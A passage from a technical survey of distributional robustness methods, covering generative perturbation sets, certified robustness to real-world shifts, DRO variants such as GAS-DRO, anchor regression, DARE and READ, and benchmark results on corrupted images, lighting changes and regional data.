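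Direct measurement gives better evidence. On test pairs, the closest image the search found in the set had a mean squared error of about 0.005 per pixel, compared with 0.029 for random members. The 0.005 figure is an average, so some pairs may have much larger errors.

The theorem also doesn't cover unseen kinds of shift. Its assumptions concern the pair in question, and a generator trained on fog may reconstruct a drawing badly. The theorem doesn't limit how far the set departs from real alterations either. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except for a narrow spike. As the spike gets taller and narrower, the average error goes to zero while the maximum goes to infinity, and an adversary looks for such maxima. The theory also doesn't ensure that altered images keep their labels.

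They set the radius to the smallest value that includes the mean code of every validation pair. One unusual pair can determine the radius, so the set is large. They prefer a set that is too large to one that leaves out real alterations, but this can make training conservative.

### Corrupted photographs

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Wong and Kolter applied twelve standard corruptions, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to its images at the highest severity and trained the CVAE on pairs of clean and corrupted images. They then trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on the same twelve corruptions and on three others: Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of saturation.

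The table gives accuracies in percent. The last two columns use the worst code that a gradient search finds within the stated radius. Half of the real corruptions have codes within radius 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2.

| Training | Clean | Twelve corruptions | Three held-out corruptions | Worst code, radius 3.9 | Worst code, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
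| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random codes | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst-case codes | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
| Worst-case pixels ($\ell_2$) | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 48.1 | 20.6 |

Training on worst-case codes gave the highest accuracy on the held-out corruptions, almost five points above training directly on corrupted images. Training on random codes did nearly as well, at 89.6%, so most of the gain over ordinary augmentation came from the variety of the generator's output, which includes blends between corruptions. Searching for the worst case added little to this accuracy, but it raised worst-case accuracy at radius 10.2 by 12 points.

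The held-out corruptions are a mild test of generalization. Each belongs to a category in the training data (blur, weather or digital effects), and Gaussian blur looks much like the defocus blur that the generator was trained on. AugMix, a general augmentation method that used none of the twelve corruptions, reached 82.9% accuracy on the held-out ones. Its improvement over standard training was about two thirds of the improvement from worst-case codes, even though Wong and Kolter could not reproduce AugMix's published accuracy.

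The same radius also covers different corruptions to different extents, because each corruption tends to occupy its own range of distances in this generator. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost, fog and glass blur. An accuracy of 66.1% at radius 3.9 is therefore evidence about a few mild corruptions, not about weaker versions of all twelve.

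### Changes of lighting

Real photographs gave a less favorable result. Wong and Kolter used a collection of about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. No lighting condition counts as the original, so the CVAE learned from random pairs of photographs of the same scene. The accuracies in percent were:

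| Training | Real lighting, new scenes | Worst code, radius 7.35 | Worst code, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| All real lighting conditions | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random codes | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst-case codes | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

Training on worst-case codes protected best against the generator's worst images, but the network trained on real photographs was 3.5 points more accurate under real lighting. Training on photographs may therefore be better for someone who already has them for every condition. At radius 17, which covers all the validation pairs, the adversary had begun to add dark shadows that obscured objects, so some of the remaining errors may be on images that people could not label either.

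### The cost of paired data

Pairs are easy to get for artificial corruptions, which a program can produce, and for a fixed camera. For other shifts, they can be expensive or impossible to collect. For example, nobody can observe the same customer both with and without a promotion that has already changed that customer's behavior.

A few altered copies of each example may be enough. On rotated, shifted and rescaled digits, training with one altered copy of each digit gave a closest-match error of 0.10, about the same as the 0.11 from altering the digit afresh each time it was used. But this still required tens of thousands of digits, and the alterations were simple.

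An alternative that does not require matching pairs is to train a network to translate images from one dataset into the style of another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this as model-based robust deep learning, where the "model" is a model of natural variation. For several benchmarks, including PACS, the translation network is MUNIT, an existing image-to-image architecture. Without pairs, however, the user has no altered version of each image to compare with the network's output, so it is harder to check that a translated dog is still the same dog.

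### Proving that a prediction stays the same

A gradient search can miss the worst code, so surviving it proves nothing. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use formal verification instead. For a fixed image $x$, they join the generator to the classifier and treat the result as one network whose only input is the code:

$$F_x(u)=f(G(x,u)).$$

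They then try to prove that $F_x$ predicts the correct label for every $u$ with $\|u\|\le\varepsilon$. This is the usual verification problem for small perturbations, except that the perturbations change a code instead of pixels.

Most verifiers handle only piecewise-linear functions, but the generator's last layer normally uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues therefore bound each sigmoid above and below with straight lines, and the verifier treats every value between them as possible. If none of these values can change the label, the label cannot change in the actual network.

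If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method checks it against the real sigmoids. If it agrees with them, it is an actual error. If it doesn't, the method adds bounds made of two line segments that exclude it, then runs the verifier again. Adding bounds only where needed keeps the problem small, which matters because even a small color image requires 3,072 sigmoids.

They tested 100 correctly classified images for each kind of shift, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The number of images with a proof was:

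| Shift | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10: Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

Some images may lack a proof only because the verifier ran out of time, not because the classifier can get them wrong. But the radii are small. Even with a one-dimensional code, a radius of 0.5 holds only 38% of the prior's probability, and a radius of 0.1 holds 8%. With more dimensions, the shares are smaller. The proofs therefore cover only a narrow range of alterations around the generator's typical alteration for each image.

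Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on sheared digits. Standard training gave 71.6% accuracy on generated images, and the verifier certified 62.4% of the images tested at radius 0.1. Adversarial training on pixels, which gives general protection against small pixel changes, raised these figures to 79.5% and 73.8%. Model-based data augmentation, which uses knowledge of the type of shift by training on the generator's images, raised them much further, to 96.5% and 86.6%.

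Accuracy did not reliably predict what the verifier could prove. Invariant risk minimization, a method designed for data from several environments, had almost the same accuracy on generated images as adversarial training (78.7%), but a certified rate of only 37.0%.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. If the generator never produces thick fog, a proof about its images does not cover thick fog. They suggest that people inspect the counterexamples, since an implausible image points to a fault in the generator and a realistic one to a fault in the classifier. Inspection can reveal images that should not be in the set, but it cannot show what the set is missing. The networks they can verify are also much smaller than the standard ones.

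### Smoothing over codes

Randomized smoothing works with larger networks. It adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote of the predictions. With normal noise of standard deviation $s$, if the winning label has probability $p$ above 1/2, no perturbation smaller than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Wong and Kolter apply this to codes. With their largest noise level, they certified 39.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 3.9 and none at radius 10.2. The same noise lowered accuracy on held-out corruptions to 65.0%, which is below the accuracy of standard training.

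Using codes also weakens what the certificate implies about a deployed classifier. The certificate concerns votes on $G(x,u+\text{noise})$, which start from the original image. A deployed classifier receives only the altered image $G(x,u)$, so it would have to vote on $G(G(x,u),\text{noise})$. The two procedures are equivalent in pixel space, where the alteration and the noise are both added to the image, but they need not be for a learned generator. The certificate carries over if they give the same distribution of images, which training the CVAE does not ensure. Formal verification avoids this problem because it concerns the classifier's prediction on the altered image itself.

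### Transformations known in advance

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the difficulty with smoothing by using known transformations $T(x,\theta)$ whose parameters add up:

$$T(T(x,\theta_1),\theta_2)=T(x,\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

An example is a color shift, which multiplies the red, green and blue channels by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$ and then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest $\theta$ that turns one into the other, or infinity if none does. Doubling the red channel therefore moves an image a distance of at most 1, however many pixels it changes.

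This distance defines an order-1 Wasserstein distance between distributions, with labels fixed as usual. The classifier applies one random transformation to each image before making its prediction. If the target lies within $\rho$ of the source, the accuracies of this randomized classifier satisfy

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P-\mathrm{acc}_Q|\le\psi(\rho).$$

Here $\psi$ is a concave, non-decreasing function that bounds how much the distribution of the random transformation changes when its center moves by a given distance. For normal noise with standard deviation $s$, it is $\psi(\rho)=\mathrm{erf}\big(\rho/(2\sqrt2\,s)\big)$.

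The proof compares an image with its shifted version. Because parameters add when shifts are composed, randomizing both images gives two noise distributions over the same parameters with different centers. The chance of a correct prediction can differ between them by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The proof then averages this bound over the optimal transport plan, and because $\psi$ is concave, the average is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. The bound does not weaken as networks get deeper, because it does not depend on the network's Lipschitz constant.

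With $s=10$, a shift of average length 1 can lower accuracy by at most four percentage points. More noise makes the bound change more slowly as the shift grows, but usually makes the images harder to classify. Kumar and colleagues computed certificates with 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds.

With some kinds of randomization, the guarantee no longer depends on distance. For color shifts, the classifier can pick one channel at random, rescale it and set the others to zero. Multiplying the channels by constants beforehand then makes no difference, so $\psi=0$, and the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% for color shifts of any finite size. For hue shifts, a random rotation through the full circle has the same effect and gives 87.9%, compared with 10% for uniform guessing.

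The guarantees are this strong because the randomization discards the information that the shift changes. As with any invariance, this is safe only if that information is not needed to determine the label. The guarantee also applies only to targets that the transformation can produce. No change of color can turn a photograph into a drawing or into a photograph taken in fog, so both are at an infinite distance from it. Kumar and colleagues name weather and facial expressions as harder cases for future work. A learned generator could describe such changes, but the theorem would cover it only if someone showed that applying two of its codes in turn has the same effect as applying their sum.

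### Generators of whole distributions

A generator can also represent a whole data distribution, without starting from an original image. It can learn from source data alone, so it needs no examples of the shift. DRAGEN (Ren and Majumdar, 2022) defines a Wasserstein ball in the latent space of such a generator. An adversary moves latent codes a limited distance, and the generator turns them into data.

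*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* drops the ball and limits the generator's parameters $\theta$ directly. Let $P_\theta$ be the distribution it produces, and let $J(\theta)$ be its reconstruction loss on source data. The method, GAS-DRO, solves

$$\min_f\;\max_{\theta:\,J(\theta)\le\epsilon}\;R_{P_\theta}(f).$$

The adversary may change the generator to produce harder data as long as it still models the source well. For diffusion models and variational autoencoders, the paper proves that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is at most $J(\theta)$ plus terms that do not depend on $\theta$. A standard KL ball limits the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which is infinite if $Q$ contains anything new. Under the paper's constraint, the generator may produce new kinds of data but must still give probability to the old ones.

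This direction of the divergence has a consequence for coverage. Suppose a distribution contains the source with weight $1-\beta$ and entirely new data with weight $\beta$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)=-\log(1-\beta).$$

An equal mixture of photographs and drawings has a divergence of 0.69, but for drawings alone the divergence is infinite. The method can therefore prepare a model for drawings only when they are mixed with photographs. An equal mixture of photographs and random noise also has a divergence of 0.69, so limiting the divergence does not make the new data realistic. Any realism has to come from the generator's architecture, its initial training and any further limits set by the reconstruction loss.

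The algorithm starts with a diffusion model trained on the source. In each round, it adjusts the diffusion model to increase the predictor's loss on generated data, with a penalty on $J(\theta)$ that rises when $J(\theta)$ exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. Differentiating through sampling is hard, so the adjustment uses reinforcement learning methods that need only the samples and their losses. The predictor then trains on samples from the adjusted model. The paper proves that, under smoothness assumptions and with enough steps, the procedure approaches an approximately stationary point.

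It also gives a condition for covering real targets. If some generator within the budget lies within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of the worst possible target, and the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, then the risk on that target exceeds the worst-case risk over the set by at most $L\Gamma$. This is the usual Lipschitz bound, with the distance measured from the nearest generator instead of the source. A user who does not know the target cannot calculate $\Gamma$.

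The main experiment forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity. The predictor trained on data from California for 2023 and 2024, and the tests used earlier years there and four years each from Texas, Queensland and Britain. The mean squared errors, averaged over 14 test sets, were:

| Method | Average error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
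| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every test set. About 62% of its average improvement over ordinary training came from adding ordinary samples from the diffusion model, and the rest came from the worst-case step. The worst-case step contributed more here than it did to accuracy on held-out image corruptions.

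These shifts are real differences between regions and years, so the result is more relevant to deployment than tests on artificial corruptions. But a test set's distance from the training data was a poor predictor of its difficulty. Queensland's 2021 data was farther from the training data than its 2023 data (0.305 against 0.203), yet GAS-DRO's error was lower on the 2021 data (0.0186 against 0.0509).

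## Sets shaped by several training environments

Distance from the source can be a poor guide to difficulty, partly because it ignores direction. If the training data come from several environments, such as cities, years or styles of image, the differences between them show which directions vary. One way to use this information is to compute the average features in each environment and the covariance matrix $S$ of those averages. A natural set of shifts $v$ in the average features is then the ellipsoid

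$$\{v : v^\top S^{-1}v\le r^2\}.$$

It is long in directions where the environments differ a lot and short where they nearly agree.

### An ellipse and a circle of equal area

Suppose the environment averages of two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. For $r=2$, the ellipse has half-axes of 4 and 1, so it has the same area as a circle of radius 2. A target whose average has moved by $(3, 0.5)$ lies inside the ellipse, because $9/16+0.25\approx0.81$ is below 1, but outside the circle, because it has moved a distance of 3.04. A target that has moved by $(0, 1.5)$ lies inside the circle but outside the ellipse, so the ellipse is the better choice only if future shifts resemble past ones.

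A circle of radius 3.04 would cover the first target, but it has 2.3 times the area of the ellipse and makes the head more conservative. If a linear head uses only the second feature, with a weight of 1, shifts in the ellipse change its output by at most 1, while shifts in the circle can change it by 3.04. Training against the circle therefore penalizes the use of a feature that has barely varied.

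Dividing each feature by its standard deviation across environments turns the ellipse into a circle. Several environments can thus provide the units that features otherwise lack. Wang, Xie and colleagues used their source domains to set only the center and radius of each class's ball, so the ball extends as far in directions where the domains agree as in directions where they differ.

### Anchor regression

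Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, prove exactly which shifts a method of this kind protects against. The anchor $A$ is a variable that influences the training data without being influenced by them, such as a label for the environment. For a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, let $R_b=y-x^\top b$ be the residual, and let $P_AR_b$ be the part of it that a linear function of $A$ can predict. With all variables centered, anchor regression chooses

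$$b^\gamma=\arg\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(R_b-P_AR_b)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_AR_b)^2\big].$$

If $A$ labels the environment, $P_AR_b$ is the average residual in that environment. The first term measures how much residuals vary within environments, and the second measures how far the environment averages are from zero. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes a predictor more for predicting too high on average in one environment and too low in another.

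The guarantee assumes a linear causal model, which may include hidden variables $H$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\H\end{pmatrix}=B\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\H\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon+MA.$$

Here $B$ describes how the variables affect one another, $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of $A$, and $M$ describes how the anchor affects each variable. In the target, a shift $v$ replaces $MA$, while $B$ and the distribution of the noise stay the same. For every $b$ and $\gamma>0$, the objective then equals the worst-case squared error

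$$\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(y-x^\top b)^2\big],\qquad C^\gamma=\big\{v: vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\big\},$$

where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. This set is an ellipsoid whose axes come from the variation that the anchor caused in training. It has no width in directions that the anchor did not affect, and increasing $\gamma$ fourfold doubles its length in the others.

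The proof relies on linearity. Solving the model for the residual gives $R_b=w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$, where the vector $w$ depends on $b$ and $B$. The expected squared error is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]+(w^\top v)^2$. The first term is the within-environment term of the objective. By the definition of $C^\gamma$, the second term is at most $\gamma\,w^\top M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]M^\top w$, which is $\gamma$ times the between-environment term. Some $v$ in the set attains this bound.

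In one of their examples, the anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $x=A+H+\varepsilon_x$ and $y=x+2H+\varepsilon_y$, where $H$ and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The best coefficient works out to $b^\gamma=(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. The mean squared errors on targets in which something pushes $x$ up by a fixed amount are:

| Method | Coefficient | No push | Push of 1.8 | Push of 5 |
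|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| $\gamma\to\infty$ | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

For $\gamma=5$, the set contains pushes of up to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The limit $\gamma\to\infty$ recovers the causal effect of $x$ on $y$. Its error is the same for every push, but is the lowest of the four only for pushes above 3.46. These targets also involve a Y|X-shift, because after a push, a given value of $x$ implies a lower $H$ and therefore a lower expected $y$. Most transport sets exclude such changes by keeping each example's label fixed.

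If the anchor acts on the hidden variable instead, the set contains shifts in that variable. In a second example, with this kind of anchor, the causal coefficient did worse than least squares at every strength of shift. The choice of anchor therefore matters as much as the choice of $\gamma$.

When the variables are jointly Gaussian, $\gamma$ can also be interpreted without a causal model. It determines which quantile of the squared error, across values of the anchor, anchor regression minimizes. For the 95th percentile, $\gamma$ is 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom.

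Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested this idea on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, which they predicted from four weather variables with the day as the anchor. On held-out days, a $\gamma$ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of daily error, 10% below that of least squares. For low percentiles, values of $\gamma$ below 1 were slightly better.

They define a similar objective for nonlinear predictors but have no comparably simple description of the shifts it covers. They conjecture that this objective behaves much like the linear version. The exact theorem could apply to a linear head on fixed features, but only if the features, the label and the hidden variables jointly follow a linear model.

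### Domain-adjusted regression

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, give a reason to concentrate on the head. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several image domains, froze its features, and fitted a new linear head to labeled examples from those domains and the test domain. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points above the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a whole network trained on the same examples. Ordinary training had therefore already produced features that work in the new domain, as in DFR's Waterbirds results, but finding the right head without labels from that domain is difficult.

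Their method, DARE, adjusts each environment's features separately before fitting one head to all of them. If $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$, it solves

$$\min_\beta\sum_e\mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}z,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1K\mathbf{1}\;\text{ for every } e.$$

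The constraint requires the head to give all $K$ classes equal probability at each environment's average. Shifting the features by that average then does not change the prediction, so the user does not need to know the target's average. The target's covariance is also unknown, so DARE replaces the target's adjustment with the average of the training environments' adjustments.

The theory assumes that the features in each environment $e$ are a linear transformation $z=T_es$ of a shared set of latent variables $s$, which have mean $m_e$ and identity covariance. The label depends on $\beta^{*\top}s$ plus noise, with the same $\beta^*$ in every environment. The theory also assumes that every $T_e$ has the same right singular vectors, because otherwise the covariance of the features would determine $T_e$ only up to a rotation of the latent variables.

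Under this model, the regression version of DARE returns $\Pi\beta^*$, where $\Pi$ removes every direction spanned by the environment means $m_e$. The classification version returns a positive multiple of the same vector if the latent variables are Gaussian. The head therefore ignores the directions in which the means varied and uses the rest.

The minimax theorem lets an adversary choose the target's mean and transformation, with three restrictions. The mean has length at most $\rho$. A constant $B$ limits how far errors in the guessed covariance can mix the directions that DARE uses with those it ignores. In the directions it uses, the guess must be good enough for the true coefficients to beat a prediction of zero. The worst-case excess squared error, measured on the log-odds for classification, is then

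$$(1+\rho^2)\big(\|\beta^*\|^2+2B\,\|\Pi\beta^*\|\,\|(I-\Pi)\beta^*\|\big),$$

and the theorem states that no other linear predictor has a lower worst case.

Always predicting zero, which for two classes means uniform guessing, has a worst-case excess error of $(1+\rho^2)\|\beta^*\|^2$. DARE has the same worst-case error if $B=0$, so the bound is vacuous. If $B>0$ and both components of $\beta^*$ are nonzero, predicting zero has a lower worst-case error than DARE, so the claim that DARE is optimal can't hold as stated. The theoretical case for DARE is stronger when the guessed covariance is accurate. Its excess error is then at most $(1+\rho^2)\|(I-\Pi)\beta^*\|^2$, which comes only from the directions it ignores.

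Rosenfeld and colleagues compared linear heads on identical fine-tuned features, leaving out one domain at a time. Averaged over domains, the accuracies in percent were:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 66.0 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 40.2 | 42.4 |

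The gains are modest but appear in every domain of Office-Home and DomainNet. On one VLCS collection, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.5%. With unlabeled target data, DARE can use the target's covariance, but this version did not outperform methods designed for adaptation, possibly because there were too few examples to estimate such a large matrix.

### Representation-aware DRO

Environments can also show what stays the same. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that the coefficients of related linear models lie close to a shared subspace, spanned by the columns of a matrix $\Theta$. A user might build $\Theta$ from coefficients fitted in other environments. The representation of an input is $\Theta^\top x$, and their method, READ, charges extra for changing it:

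$$c(x,x')=\|x-x'\|^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\big(\theta_j^\top(x-x')\big)^2.$$

The alignment parameter $\lambda_j$ controls the extra penalty for moving along the column $\theta_j$. With one column of length 1 and $\lambda=15$, a move along the column incurs 16 times the penalty of a move of the same length at right angles to it. A limit on the penalty that allows a move of 4 at right angles allows a move of only 1 along the column, which gives the ellipse from the earlier example. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary ball, and $\lambda=\infty$ forbids any change in the representation.

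For linear regression, worst-case training with this cost is equivalent to adding a penalty to the root-mean-square error. With one column, the squared penalty is proportional to

$$\|\beta_\perp\|^2+\frac{\|\beta_\parallel\|^2}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\beta_\parallel$ and $\beta_\perp$ are the parts of the coefficient vector along $\theta$ and at right angles to it. A large $\lambda$ lets the model rely on the shared direction almost without penalty.

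The coverage theorems concern coefficients, not whole distributions. READ's confidence region contains the coefficients that would be optimal under some distribution in the transport ball. The ball's radius is just large enough for the region to contain the current population's coefficients with, say, 95% probability in large samples. As $\lambda$ grows, the region narrows along the representation. Maintaining 95% coverage then requires a larger radius, which widens the region in the directions orthogonal to it.

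Wang, Si and Liu ask how often this region also contains the coefficients of a future population. They assume that each population's coefficients deviate randomly from a common vector in the subspace, with variance $\tau^2$ along the subspace and $\sigma^2$ orthogonal to it. These deviations are on the same scale as sampling error. If $\tau=0$, coverage rises strictly with $\lambda$. If $\tau^2$ is positive but below a certain constant, infinite alignment still covers future coefficients more often than the ordinary ball.

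With two coefficients and a one-dimensional representation, their formulas imply that if $\tau=0$ and $\sigma$ equals the standard error, the ordinary 95% region contains a future population's coefficients 78% of the time. The region with infinite alignment contains them 95% of the time. If almost all the variation is instead along the representation, and $\tau$ equals the standard error, the ordinary region still has 78% coverage, but the region with infinite alignment has only 74%. READ's advantage therefore depends on identifying the stable direction correctly.

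The higher coverage also comes with less precision. At infinite alignment, the region becomes unbounded in the orthogonal directions as the sample grows. In the example, it becomes a strip containing every possible value of the second coefficient, so the 95% coverage provides no evidence about that coefficient. Wang, Si and Liu acknowledge that better coverage can mean more uncertainty in the orthogonal directions.

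Infinite alignment keeps its advantage when $\Theta$ is estimated with error, provided there are at least two orthogonal directions and both $\tau^2$ and the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces are small enough. The proof shows by continuity that suitable limits exist but gives no formula for them, so a user cannot check whether an estimated representation is close enough. A related theorem covers the case where differences between populations stay fixed as the sample grows. Alignment improves coverage there too, but the theorem does not guarantee 95% coverage.

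In simulations with many source models, READ's average error on future populations was 25.7% lower than ordinary Wasserstein DRO's. But the simulations set $\tau$ equal to $\sigma$, so the gain may come from better estimation using the source models as well as from the set's shape. On real data, the task was to predict nine cell-surface proteins from the activity of 400 genes, with $\Theta$ built from four batches of bone-marrow cells. For more than half the proteins, the share of variance explained was more than 0.1 higher with READ than with ordinary DRO. READ used 360 labeled cells from each target batch for training and validation, so the result is evidence of useful transfer rather than protection against an unseen shift.

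The theorems assume that the representation $\Theta^\top x$ is a fixed linear function of the inputs, so they do not cover a deep network's encoder, which transforms the input space differently in different places. One could treat the network's frozen features as the inputs, but the label would then have to follow a linear model in those features in every population. Wang, Si and Liu leave neural networks to future work.

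### Moving examples within groups

Group DRO covers any mixture of the training groups, so its set extends all the way from one group to another but has no width in other directions. The hierarchical ambiguity sets in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* add some width by letting each group's examples move:

$$\Big\{\sum_k q_kQ_k:\; q_k\ge0,\;\sum_k q_k=1,\; W_\infty(Q_k,P_k)\le\epsilon_k\Big\},\qquad\epsilon_k=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_k}}.$$

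The method measures distance between last-layer features and keeps labels fixed. Because the radius depends on the group's size $n_k$, a group with a hundredth as many examples gets a radius ten times as large. Training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case risk:

$$\max_k\;\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\Big[\sup_{\|z'-g(x)\|\le\epsilon_k}\ell(h(z'),y)\Big].$$

The worst-case loss over features is only an upper bound because the adversary can choose unreachable features. Jo, Kim and Chae expect the difference to be negligible in deep networks but do not prove it. Each training step moves an example's features once along the gradient, projects them back into the ball, increases the weight of groups with high losses, and updates the network.

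Their altered benchmarks change only the smallest group between training and testing. In a dataset of colored digits, the group's test images are rotated by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wear glasses only in testing. The comparison includes LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, and PDE, which starts from a balanced subset and gradually adds data. Worst-group accuracies in percent were:

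| Method | Digits: original | Digits: altered | Waterbirds: original | Waterbirds: altered | CelebA: original | CelebA: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 65.9 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 42.9 | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| DFR | 59.8 | 28.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 | 65.3 | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Hierarchical set | 73.6 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

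The two increases on Waterbirds come from labeling errors, since three landbird species are labeled "waterbird" in the original data. With these labels corrected, the original scores are 94.1% for group DRO and 95.1% for the hierarchical set, both above the altered scores.

Glasses caused the largest losses. The hierarchical set reduced them considerably, but worst-group accuracy with it still fell by 18 points. Within each group the set is an ordinary ball, so it does not identify glasses as a likely change. Higher accuracy also does not prove that the altered group lies inside its ball.

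### How many environments it takes

All of these methods require training environments that vary in the same ways the target will. Anchor regression covers only shifts in the directions that the anchor affected, however large $\gamma$ is. READ requires the representation to stay stable in future populations, and the hierarchical set excludes entirely new groups. Rosenfeld and colleagues call a limit on new kinds of variation a "no-free-lunch necessity", because a learner cannot learn how to use a type of variation that is absent from its training data.

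The averages of $E$ environments can differ in at most $E-1$ directions. The bicycle data contain about 730 days and four weather variables, so variation across days can cover all four directions. On PACS, a user trains on three styles, whose averages differ in at most two of the 2,048 feature directions of a standard ResNet-50. An ellipsoid built from these averages alone has no width in the other 2,046.

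Rosenfeld and colleagues prove how many environments DARE needs if some directions never vary and the environment means are Gaussian in the others. If the means vary in 20 directions, 20 environments are enough to identify all of them. With only $E$ environments, fewer than 20, the extra risk shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{r/E}$, where the effective rank $r$ is the total variance of the means divided by the largest variance in any direction. The bound also contains a second factor, the largest variance divided by the smallest gap between successive variances. If the variance halves from each direction to the next, this factor exceeds 500,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a handful of environments even though $r$ is just under 2.

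In practice, DARE improved accuracy on three of four benchmarks with only three to five training domains. The unseen domain's covariance was close to the average of the training covariances, so it could be estimated from a few domains. The mean could not be estimated this way, and accuracy was substantially worse when Rosenfeld and colleagues tried it instead of making the head ignore the mean.

Users can run a similar check by leaving out some environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing $\gamma$ this way, making sure that no anchor value appears in both training and testing. The bicycle data have hundreds of days to leave out, but PACS has only four styles.

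## Tests against shifts that occurred in practice

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used census and traffic records to test DRO on shifts that occurred in practice, such as training a model in one state and using it in another. The census records cover every US state and Puerto Rico, so they allow many more such tests than PACS, which has only four styles to leave out. The testbed had five tabular datasets and 60,000 configurations of DRO and class-balancing methods. An August 2025 revision extended it to eight datasets, 172 source–target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The most common shifts were Y|X-shifts, in which the relationship between the features and the outcome changes, and DRO did no better than ordinary training.

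### Measuring each kind of shift

The testbed relies on the decomposition of Cai and colleagues, which compares source and target losses on a shared distribution $S$ of inputs that occur in both. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a 2024 talk on this work, explains how to estimate it. The user trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The shared inputs are those it cannot place with confidence. With equally many examples from each side, a natural choice is

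$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

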